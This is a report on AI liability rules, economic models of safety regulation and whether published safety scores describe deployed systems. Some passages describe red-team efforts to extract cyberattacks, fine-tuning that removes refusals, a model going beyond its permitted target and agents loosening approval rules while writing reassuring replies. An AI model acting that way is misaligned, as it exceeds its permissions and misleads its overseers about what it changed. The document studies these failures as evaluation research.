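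How much an audit should count depends on what it covered. SB 813 defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a company can have good controls while its product harms people those controls do not cover. A companion law, AB 1405, should make such gaps easier to see by requiring each audit report to describe the audit's scope and limitations, along with remedies for any deficiencies. No court has yet had to weigh such an audit, because the agency's criteria for SB 813 are not due until May 2027, a deadline the governor moved up from 2028 by order.

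### Trading certification for protection

Dean Ball argues for a stronger reward in a paper he wrote as a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it. In his proposal, a government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Developers choose whether to take part, and those that pass are protected from tort claims when someone misuses their models, unless they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They stay liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing.

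Ball compares AI models to the telephone network and the electricity grid. If a fraudster deceives thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, because telephones have too many uses for the company to answer for them all, and intelligence has even more. Liability for negligence usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and Ball doubts that any use of human-level intelligence would count as unforeseeable to the company that built it. He also worries that juries without technical knowledge would decide the first safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

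The protection would deprive victims of compensation, so certification would have to reduce misuse enough to make up for it. Suppose misuse causes losses of £20 million a year, the criminals have no money, and courts order developers to pay a quarter of the losses. Ball reports that roughly half of such awards reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. Victims would therefore receive £2.5 million and bear £17.5 million themselves. With the protection, they would receive nothing from developers, so they would be better off only if certification cut losses from misuse by more than 12.5%. If the full award reached them, the cut would have to exceed 25%.

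In general, victims gain if certification prevents a larger share of losses than they would otherwise have recovered. That share must be net of any added losses, because developers who no longer fear these claims may take less care over anything the certifier does not check. Ball does not estimate how much misuse certification would prevent.

The Senate committee feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every developer that used it. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The signed California law addresses part of this problem by forbidding payments that depend on an assessment's result.

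*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary on Ball's paper, argues that losing future business is too weak a threat to certifiers. It proposes requiring certifiers to put up their own money, which could also compensate victims, and requiring developers to carry insurance. Ball mentions $500 million of property damage as a possible threshold above which developers' protection from liability could weaken or end. The commentary suggests starting at two to three times $23.8 million, its figure for the median American award among those above $10 million. This lower threshold would expose developers to many more claims and give their insurers a reason to examine the tests closely.

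The proposal would not directly affect the case of the missing allergy, since a clinic that uses medical software as intended is not misusing it. Much would depend on who defined misuse. If a law relied on the provider's own terms, the provider could gain more protection by excluding more uses, including ones it knew were common.

### Should the provider or the deployer answer for the harm?

One argument for holding deployers responsible is that they know the setting in which the system is used. The clinic knows its patients and staff, and it can have a nurse check each note for £6. The provider sells the same model to hospitals, banks and novelists, and cannot design safeguards for each of them. If it had to pay for every customer's mistakes, it would probably charge careful customers more or stop selling to hospitals.

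Ball adds that claimants would pursue the provider even when another firm was more at fault. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with few safeguards, using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American victim would find Anthropic by far the easiest of these companies to sue. Makers of models that anyone can download would be in an even worse position, because a claimant could always argue that keeping the model closed would have been safer.

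The first argument for holding providers responsible is that some faults are already in the model when customers receive it. A clinic cannot retrain a model or inspect its training data. Even Ball lists tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security weaknesses and making models resistant to attempts to get round their safeguards. A fault in the model also reaches every customer at once. If 1,000 deployers each spend £10,000 guarding against it, they spend £10 million in total, while the provider might fix it once for £1 million.

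The Future of Life Institute argues that most deployers are small or medium-sized firms that probably can't change a provider's terms and are unlikely to know how much risk they are accepting. The patient has no part in negotiating those terms. Bargaining might put the risk in the right place if the parties negotiated as equals, because a provider that could fix a fault cheaply would accept liability for it and charge a little more.

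The two arguments concern different faults, and each is strong for the fault it addresses. A blanket cap applies equally to both. Under Anthropic's terms, the software company can recover no more than 12 months' fees, whether the omission came from the model or from the company's own badly written prompt. Asgari and colleagues' rewritten prompts showed that a bad prompt can cause omissions.

The intellectual-property indemnities come closer to matching liability with control. The provider is liable for the data it chose, and the customer loses its protection if it switches off the filters or alters the output. A provider could offer similar cover for injuries, limited to the tested configuration and to uses it had approved. A buyer could then learn something from a safety score about who would pay if the product failed. The provider might respond by approving very few uses, and formal models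 of safety effort give conflicting results on whether moving responsibility to one firm makes the final product safer. But providers already accept uncapped liability for copyright claims, so they cannot object to the principle of covering a customer's losses, only to the size and uncertainty of this risk.

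## Can a safety rule aimed at one firm make the final product less safe?

Suppose a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for medical note-taking software and holds only the software company to it. The provider of the underlying AI model now knows that its customer must make up for any safety work it skips. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used a mathematical model to show that the provider may cut back so far that the finished product is less safe than it would be with no rule. In a different model, from Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), such a rule never reduces total safety investment. Neither model uses data from real firms, so the results differ because of the models' assumptions.

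### A safety floor for the deployer

Laufer and colleagues treat the building of an AI product as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the provider, the deployer, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue from the finished product.
3. The provider invests in its model and brings it to a safety level x.
4. The deployer raises safety from x to s and sells the product.

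Each firm wants the highest profit and can foresee how the other will respond. If either walks away, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, where safety is the only thing that buyers pay for, the profits are

provider's profit = δrs − c₀x²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − x)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. Because the costs are quadratic, each improvement costs more than the last.

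Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The deployer adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it earns, which happens at 0.25. It adds this amount whatever the provider did, so each unit of safety the provider adds raises final safety by one unit. The provider therefore also adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.25² = 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

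Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. If the provider invests nothing, the deployer has to make the whole safety investment itself. This costs the deployer 0.49² = 0.2401 and earns it 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of about 0.005. The provider earns 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than its old profit of 0.1875. The provider therefore stops investing, and final safety drops to 0.49.

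The provider could also have stopped investing before the rule, but the deployer would still have added only 0.25, and the provider would have earned just 0.125 from such an unsafe product. The floor removes this loss by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall in safety. Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, compares the rule to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers.

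### Which floors backfire

With the same figures, any floor θ between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. If the provider invests nothing and the deployer just meets the floor, the provider earns θ/2, which is more than 0.1875 when θ is above 0.375. The deployer earns θ/2 − θ², which is positive as long as θ is below 0.5. Safety falls most, by a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.375.

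Floors below the harmful range change nothing, because the provider does better by carrying on as before. Floors between 0.5 and 2 make the product safer than it was, and above 2 the firms can't make a profit. The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore broader than the result. But a regulator who sets the floor slightly below what products already achieve, which might seem cautious, would make the product less safe.

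Laufer and colleagues proved that with costs of this form, some floor on the deployer makes the product less safe whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. If the floor is a small amount ε below the safety the product would have reached without it, the provider loses δrε in revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, but saves a fixed amount by cutting its investment. For a small enough ε, the saving is larger. If the provider can stop investing altogether without driving the deployer out, the harmful range begins δr/(4c₀) below the unregulated level. This distance is 0.125 in the example. It would be 0.05 if the provider received 20% of the revenue instead of half, because a provider with a small share invests little even without a floor.

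A safety floor can make the product less safe even when the deployer is bad at safety work. If safety costs the deployer ten times as much (c₁ = 10), the product's safety reaches 0.275 with no rule, and floors from about 0.16 to 0.275 lower it. The provider has to invest enough to keep the deployer from quitting, but it can still cut back a lot.

Renegotiating the revenue split doesn't prevent the effect either. In one of the paper's examples, the firms learn of the 0.49 floor and then choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The provider, whose share rises to about 88%, invests 0.245 and earns about 0.37. The deployer is left with nothing, and final safety is still 0.49.

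A fuller version of the game adds a second quality, performance, which also costs money and attracts buyers. In a revision of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that if both firms would invest in both qualities without a rule, at least one safety floor on the deployer would make the final product less safe. This holds if safety work lowers the cost of performance, leaves it unchanged, or raises it only moderately.

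A safety rule cannot make the product less safe if the market would have produced no safety, because safety cannot fall below zero. Backfiring is therefore a risk for the kinds of safety that buyers already pay for. A clinic may pay more for accurate notes, but an employer has less reason to pay for a recruitment tool that treats rejected applicants fairly. Where buyers would pay nothing to protect third parties, a weak minimum standard can only help those third parties.

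### Customers outside the rule

A provider usually sells the same model to several industries, and a rule may cover only one. Suppose one deployer makes medical software and another makes legal software, with the same costs and equal revenue split as before. Laufer and colleagues' formulas allow for several deployers, though their paper does not work through this case. With no rule, the provider invests 0.5 because it earns money from both products, and both products reach 0.75.

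The regulator then sets a floor of 0.74 for the medical software only. The provider halves its investment to 0.25, and its profit rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.74 on medical software |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety of the medical software | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Safety of the legal software | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The medical software still passes and is hardly less safe, while the legal software loses a third of its safety. Lawyers and their clients now bear more risk because of a rule that does not apply to them, and a regulator who tests only medical software would miss that increase.

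### Regulation as a commitment device

In the same model, a rule can also make the product safer and raise both firms' profits. Suppose there is again one deployer and the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the finished product. Each firm contributes 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives revenue of 0.5. Safety doubles to 1, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

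The firms could not reach this result with a promise. If the provider went first and invested 0.5, the deployer would do best to break its word and add only 0.25. The deployer would then earn 0.3125 and the provider only 0.125. The provider would expect this and so would not invest 0.5. The two floors together act as a commitment device, the economists' term for something that binds people to a promise.

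The table compares several rules for the one-deployer example, using the paper's formulas and a fixed equal split.

| Rule | Provider's investment | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
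| Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule for the deployer alone can therefore make the product just as safe as the pair of floors would. But the deployer then earns nothing, and a slight rise in its costs would drive it out of the market unless the provider did more.

Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels benefits both. Each firm pays for its own extra work and collects a share of the revenue from both firms' extra work. They suggest this may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation, although a company might also want rules that burden its competitors.

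Safety rules can still backfire when each firm has a floor. If the provider must reach only 0.1 and the deployer 0.49, the provider cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.1, and the product's safety is again 0.49. A floor on the provider alone never backfires in this model.

### Tsoy's model

Tsoy considers one provider that supplies several competing deployers. In his example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. It may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency money or damages its reputation. The firms reduce such accidents by collecting data for safety training, and they move in this order:

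1. The provider decides how many training examples to collect (n).
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how many examples of its own to add (k).
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + nᵖ)ᵝ

where a is the cost that would remain with perfect training and b is the size of the cost that training can reduce. The formula follows scaling laws, the observed patterns by which a model's errors fall as its training data grows. The exponent β determines how fast the errors fall. The exponent p is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a deployer than examples from its own business.

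Each deployer adds examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. This gives it a target for total safety training:

T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the price of an example and A measures how much the deployer's profit depends on its costs. If the provider supplies fewer than T examples, the deployer adds enough to reach T, and otherwise it adds none.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an example costs any firm £1, β is 1 and bA is 100, so T is 10. Suppose also that p is one half, so the provider's n examples count as √n. There are 16 deployers, which pay flat subscription fees and have the same bargaining power as the provider. The provider then collects 16 examples, which count as 4, and each deployer adds 6.

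The provider is investing too little. If it collected 64 examples, which count as 8, each deployer would need only 2 of its own. The provider would spend £48 more and the deployers £64 less between them. But because fees split the benefit equally, the provider would recover only £32 of its £48. The deployers would be willing to pay for the extra work as a group, but each bargains alone after the provider has invested. The product is equally safe either way, so the underinvestment in this example only wastes £16.

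A floor of 9 on the deployers' products changes nothing, because they already reach 10. With a floor of 12, the provider still collects 16 examples and each deployer adds 8 instead of 6. Tsoy proved that a floor on the deployers never reduces the provider's investment or the total, as long as the firms stay in the market. A very strict floor could make deployers stop using the model or make the provider leave the market.

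Requiring the provider to collect 64 examples would make the deployers cut their own work from 6 to 2, leaving total safety at 10. Only a requirement above 100 examples would make the product safer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, every increase in the provider's investment makes the final product safer unless a floor on the deployer is binding.

In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moved part of the deployers' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match, and safety and profits would stay the same. This version of the model assumes that the firms bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety work, which a deployer cannot do if it must accept standard terms.

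### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's squared costs, its lack of competition among deployers, and its lack of a detailed bargaining process. Changing only what the provider's fee depends on and when the firms agree on it is enough to stop the backfiring, even without competition.

In a variant of Laufer and colleagues' example, with one deployer and the same squared costs, the firms agree on a fee instead of sharing revenue. They set it after the provider has invested, at half of the deployer's gain, which is its revenue minus the cost of its own safety work. With no rule, the provider invests 0.25 and the deployer adds 0.5, so the product's safety reaches 0.75. The provider earns 0.1875, compared with 0.125 if it invested nothing.

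Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.7. If the provider invests nothing, the deployer must spend 0.7² = 0.49 to earn 0.7. That leaves a gain of 0.21, and the provider's half is 0.105. The floor makes neglect less profitable for the provider because the provider shares the cost of fixing it. When the firms shared revenue instead, a floor of 0.49 raised the provider's profit from neglect from 0.125 to 0.245.

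With a single deployer, this reasoning works for costs of any shape. A floor cannot increase the deployer's gain, and it leaves that gain unchanged if the provider behaves as before. So if the fee is a fixed share of the gain, a floor that the product already meets gives the provider no reason to cut back.

The result also depends on the shape of the cost functions. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider does. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up for what the provider leaves out even when no rule requires it, so a required minimum below their own safety target gives the provider no new opportunity to leave the work to them.

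Both kinds of contract probably exist in practice. A small software company that pays a published price for each use gets no discount when a new rule raises its costs, so its contract is closer to the revenue-sharing model. A hospital chain that negotiates its own deal may be able to pass part of those costs back to the provider. If so, a weak rule is more likely to backfire in markets where deployers are small.

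### Weaknesses of both models

Both models have a single main provider. In the backfiring example, the deployer's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.005, giving it a strong reason to switch to a competitor with a safer AI model. That threat might stop the provider from cutting back, unless switching were expensive or every provider had made the same cut. Tsoy argues that adding competitors to his own model would mostly lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged.

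The models also assume perfect enforcement, meaning that a deployer below the floor either cannot sell its product or faces fines large enough to guarantee compliance. If the deployer could instead tune its product to the regulator's test, it might pass without closing the safety gap the provider left, and the harm could be larger than either model predicts.

Treating safety as one number hides trade-offs like the one Asgari and colleagues sometimes found between hallucinations and omissions. An appendix to Tsoy's paper allows for several kinds of safety, but assumes that work on one never makes another worse. Both models also assume that a deployer's work can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that further training to improve a model's performance can weaken its safeguards. If that happens, the provider's extra work on safety may not make the product safer for the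 customer.

Laufer and colleagues count end users only through what they pay. Tsoy's main measure of welfare is the firms' profits plus the value consumers get from the product, but it leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. In an appendix, Tsoy includes this harm and finds that counting it can lower the ideal investment in safety. Safer products cost less to supply, so firms sell more of them, and more sales mean more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. If training can prevent most of the harm, counting it raises the ideal investment. Neither model counts injuries to third parties.

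Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk because scaling laws describe frequent errors that decline steadily with more data. Laufer and colleagues' single safety number could in principle cover a catastrophe, but the firms value safety only as far as buyers pay for it. In either model, a disaster that cost far more than both firms were worth would barely affect their choices, so neither model can be used to judge whether a safety floor is strict enough to prevent such a disaster.

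No one has fitted either model to real spending or accident figures. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that his model is "not a measure of any existing law". The range from 0.375 to 0.5 is therefore an illustration, and a regulator cannot tell where the harmful range would lie for a real product.

### How to tell which model is right

Without waiting for a new rule, researchers could start by watching what deployers do when a provider releases a safer model. The results would favour Laufer and colleagues if deployers kept up their own checks and the finished products became safer by about as much as the model did, and Tsoy if deployers dropped some of their checks and the products stayed about as safe as before. Deployers might keep old checks out of habit or because a contract requires them, so the comparison would need to run for some time.

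A rule that applied only to deployers would test the two models more directly, especially if most products already met it. In the backfiring model, providers would spend less on safety, deployers would spend more, and products would cluster just above the minimum, whereas in Tsoy's model nothing would change. Providers' fees would give further evidence. If they fell after a stricter rule raised deployers' costs, providers would be sharing those costs, as Tsoy assumes.

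The usual way to measure a rule's effect is to compare the regulated industry with one that has no rule. That comparison could be badly wrong here because both industries may use the same model. In the example with two deployers, the safety of the medical software fell by 0.01 and that of the legal software fell by 0.25. A researcher who used the legal software as the baseline would conclude that the rule had made the medical software safer by 0.24. To avoid this error, researchers would have to test the provider's model without deployers' safeguards, both before and after the rule.

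## Does the safety score describe the system that people actually use?

Some providers already publish scores for their models without the safeguards of a finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, gives two scores for the same underlying model on the same test. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and measured the percentage of answers that did not help with the harm. The score was 94.67% in one set-up and 99.53% in the other.

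The difference comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic got the lower score by testing the model with no system prompt through its API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model. It got the higher score on claude.ai, its own chat product, with a system prompt that includes safety instructions. The table converts Anthropic's results for four models into harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests.

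| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 53 | 5 |
| Opus 5 | 37 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 33 | 8 |
| Fable 5 | 31 | 5 |

On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave a third as many harmful answers as Opus 5, but through the API it gave 46% more than Opus 5. A software company that chose Fable 5.1 for its claude.ai score and then ran it without safety instructions would have picked the less safe model. The comparison may be slightly uneven, because Anthropic averages the results with and without step-by-step reasoning for models that let users switch it off. Anthropic also grades strictly, and many of the answers it counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but still included practical details.

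### What the deployer receives

Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for both tests, so neither score describes a product that anyone uses. These safeguards include automatic checks during conversations and later monitoring for misuse.

| | API test | claude.ai test | A deployer's product using the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt with safety instructions | No | Yes | Only if the deployer supplies one |
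| Anthropic's checks and monitoring | No | No | Yes, in a looser form for some vetted customers |
| Tools | Covered by other tests | Covered by other tests | If the deployer adds them |

A deployer therefore gets more protection from Anthropic than the API score suggests, but it does not automatically get the instructions behind the claude.ai score. The deployer could copy those instructions, since Anthropic publishes the claude.ai system prompt. It would then have to test the combination, because its own instructions might conflict with Anthropic's.

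The claude.ai prompt also makes Fable 5.1 slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The model refused 0.34% of them with the prompt and none through the API. The prompt didn't help in long conversations about elections, where the model behaved appropriately 90% of the time through the API and 88% on claude.ai, which is no real difference.

### A repair to the provider's own product

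The system prompt mattered much more in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's specialists wrote descriptions of users and their tactics, and another Claude model played those users. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 passed in 60% of conversations through the API (±14 percentage points) and 94% on claude.ai (±7).

Part of this difference may come from a late change to the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way of coping with difficult emotions. Before launch, they added language to the prompt to discourage this, which partly solved the problem.

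Anthropic had treated the previous models in the same way. It reported then that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with weaknesses in how the models handled self-harm and child safety, and that it was working on those weaknesses in training for future releases. The next model's pass rate through the API was 60%, up from 54%, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether it had improved.

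Anthropic tells deployers about the difference and urges them to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. If a deployer ignores this advice or never sees it, its users get the 60% version with whatever protection Anthropic's production safeguards provide.

The repair helped people who use claude.ai and left people who use other companies' products no worse off, so on these facts alone it was not a risk transfer. It would be a transfer if Anthropic would otherwise have fixed the fault in training, which would have reached every customer. Anthropic has a reason to prefer the prompt if the public judges it mainly by claude.ai, much as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model puts every hour into the measured task. But a prompt is also the easiest thing to change just before a launch, and the scores don't show whether the repair delayed work on training.

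### Single questions and long conversations

Through the API, the same model gave a harmless answer to 99.30% of single messages about suicide and self-harm. A company that tested only single messages would have missed most of the problem.

One bad reply fails a whole conversation, so some drop in the pass rate is inevitable. If every reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, 93% of ten-reply conversations would pass. The pass rate would fall to 60% only at about 73 replies per conversation, so unless the conversations were very long, something else contributed to the drop.

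The simulated users were probably harder to handle, since they were set up to steer the model gradually towards harm. The graders also applied a broader standard, because a reply can be inappropriate without being harmful. But Anthropic's reviewers, who read conversations on many subjects, also found that the model sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn", a failure that single-message tests cannot detect. To measure it separately, a tester would have to put the same request at the beginning of some conversations and near the end of others.

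A chatbot's near-perfect safety score on single messages could be accurate and still have little relevance to the long conversations over which families have sued.

### Testing before and after safeguards

A system prompt is one of several safeguards that a provider can add to a model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that AI companies should test a model's dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, test it again afterwards, and report both results. The first test indicates how much damage the model could do if someone got round the safeguards or stole the model, and the second checks whether the safeguards work.

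Bowen and colleagues, who published the proposal through the research organisation FAR.AI, tested it on four models that were well known at the time. They measured dangerous knowledge with a set of chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests for help with a chemical weapon.

| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
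| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Because o1 knew much more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a failure of its safeguards would matter more. A deployer who saw only the right-hand column would miss this and think the two models about equally safe. The middle column alone would not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which complied with half of the dangerous requests.

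This was a demonstration of the method. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they chose questions mild enough that the models would not refuse to answer. All four models are now old, and answering chemistry questions falls far short of making a weapon.

The early test is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The deployer of such a model has to supply any filters itself, and anyone can retrain the model to refuse less. Yet Bowen and colleagues found that the makers of these models reported the least. Meta wrote only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1. Alibaba reported basic tests of Qwen-2.5 after safeguards and none before. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1, so a deployer that chose it would have had to do all the testing itself.

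Among the closed models, OpenAI had reported tests from both before and after safeguards were added for o1, Google only from after for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only from before for Claude 3.5. Anthropic's newer reports are closer to what Bowen and colleagues wanted. For some dangerous abilities, the company now tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, and it hires outside testers to attack the finished system.

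One of those tests also shows that the result depends on which system is tested. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks on known software flaws, and never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it got a working attack by combining Fable 5.1's output with work from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results unaided, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution small. Even so, real attackers can use several models, so testing one model alone leaves out part of the system available to them.

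Even a precise score can leave it unclear which configuration was tested. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model stuck on a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0%. The wording does not make clear whether Astra had its safeguards on. If it did, the safeguards might account for part of the improvement, and a customer who ran Astra without them could not expect the same result. Days later, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

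### How fine-tuning changes the score

Deployers often fine-tune a model, training it further on examples of their own task. A medical software company might fine-tune one on thousands of old consultation notes. The company would then be running a different model from the one the provider tested.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if the training examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues (2023) and several later studies for the finding that 100 harmless examples can be enough to do serious damage. Software that screens training data for toxic content would not flag them, so the deployer gets no warning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews similar results for general-purpose training data.

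More recent experiments have measured the effect on medical models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with versions that another developer had fine-tuned for medicine. Each test conversation has three turns, and a higher score means safer responses.

| Model size | Original model | After medical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 |
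| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 |

Fine-tuning lowered the larger model's safety score more than the small model's. The medical version of the larger model scored lower than the small general-purpose model, so a hospital that chose it because it sounded more suitable would have paid to run a model four times the size with a lower safety score. Both fine-tuned models came from the same series, so the result might reflect one developer's method.

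Other developers have had mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models for controlling a patient-care robot, found that safety improved in the UltraMedical models but declined in three other families of medical models. The paper's explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may make it less likely to refuse. The improvement in UltraMedical suggests that developers can avoid such declines if they plan for them.

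A deployer may not notice a decline in safety, because the measures it cares about can improve at the same time. In *SPQR* (2025), a study of image generators, harmful outputs returned after ordinary fine-tuning, while image quality often held steady or rose. A company that checked only image quality would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

Modified models are also very common. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 versions that other people had made of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The selection it examined more closely included some versions whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals and some whose documentation had no safety notes. A deployer that downloads a modified version cannot rely on the original model's score.

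These findings weaken the charge that providers shift this particular risk. The deployer does the fine-tuning, and only the deployer or its supplier can test the result, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for it. EU law gives them little incentive to accept that responsibility, because fine-tuning on 100 examples uses far less computing power than the threshold for being treated as the provider of a modified model. A provider would deserve more of the blame if it sold fine-tuning as a service and kept advertising the original score.

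### Giving the model tools

The safety of a model that can act, for example by editing files, also depends on its harness, the software that offers it tools and carries out its instructions. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a combination of model, harness and environment, any of which can change how safe the agent is. For example, a model cannot damage files if it has no permission to write to them.

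Researchers tested nine models as office assistants that could list, read and write files. A simulated user began by asking for harmless edits and later asked for a dangerous one. The agent failed only if it left a file in a state that the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe, regardless of what it told the user. Tests that grade replies can miss such failures, because an agent can write something reassuring while it loosens an approval rule. On average, the agents failed 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed least often (20.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often (92.9%).

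Bisconti and colleagues then tested some of the models in harnesses that companies use. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed slightly more often in Claude Code, at 24.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained highly vulnerable in two other harnesses. GPT-5.3's failure rate dropped to 3.8% in a set-up based on OpenAI's Codex, but the model also did less of the harmless work. No single adjustment would therefore convert a score from one harness to another.

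Deployers usually choose the harness and permissions themselves. The provider can't have tested every combination, and a deployer may not realise that its choice has made the published score less relevant. The test used an artificial office, and its nine models included several small, cheap ones, so the failure rates are not estimates of how often agents cause trouble in real workplaces.

### What public benchmarks cover

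A benchmark can also fail to match a system's real use because it has no questions about some risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists abilities and tendencies that providers should consider when they assess systemic risks, meaning severe threats to health, safety or democracy across the Union. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many questions in six well-known benchmarks relate to each item on the list.

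Prandi and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the six benchmarks' 194,955 questions into 22 categories. A question could count in more than one category. They first checked the model's judgement against human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

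| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Helping with cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

(Some of the counts vary slightly within the paper.)

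The large numbers overstate the coverage. More than four fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because Prandi and colleagues counted any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They report that the benchmarks cover 88% of what matters for the risk of harmful manipulation. That figure includes all the questions on hallucination and bias, and only 642 of the 171,846 questions behind it test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

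The zeros in Prandi and colleagues' count support the conclusion that a provider relying on these six benchmarks alone could not show that it had assessed the risks on the EU's list. They do not show that nobody tests for the missing risks, because Prandi and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that big developers mention in their public reports and left out coding tests, which could bear on both cyberattacks and AI research. Anthropic's September system card, for instance, includes tests of whether the model can carry out hidden tasks without detection and of how much it speeds up AI research.

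Some of the same researchers later helped build *Boiling the Frog*, which includes scenarios based on the code's category of losing control over AI. The nine agents failed 93.3% of the time in those scenarios, and every model failed at least 70% of the time. So the agents did worst on a kind of risk that the popular benchmarks barely covered. An agent fails this test by making an unsafe change that a user asked for, which is much less dramatic than a system escaping human control.

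Tests that researchers have designed specifically for safety have gaps too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them:

- 170 (81%) looked only for known risks, using triggers chosen in advance.
- 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results.
- 143 (68%) tested single exchanges instead of conversations.
- 72 (34%) stated which risks they left out.

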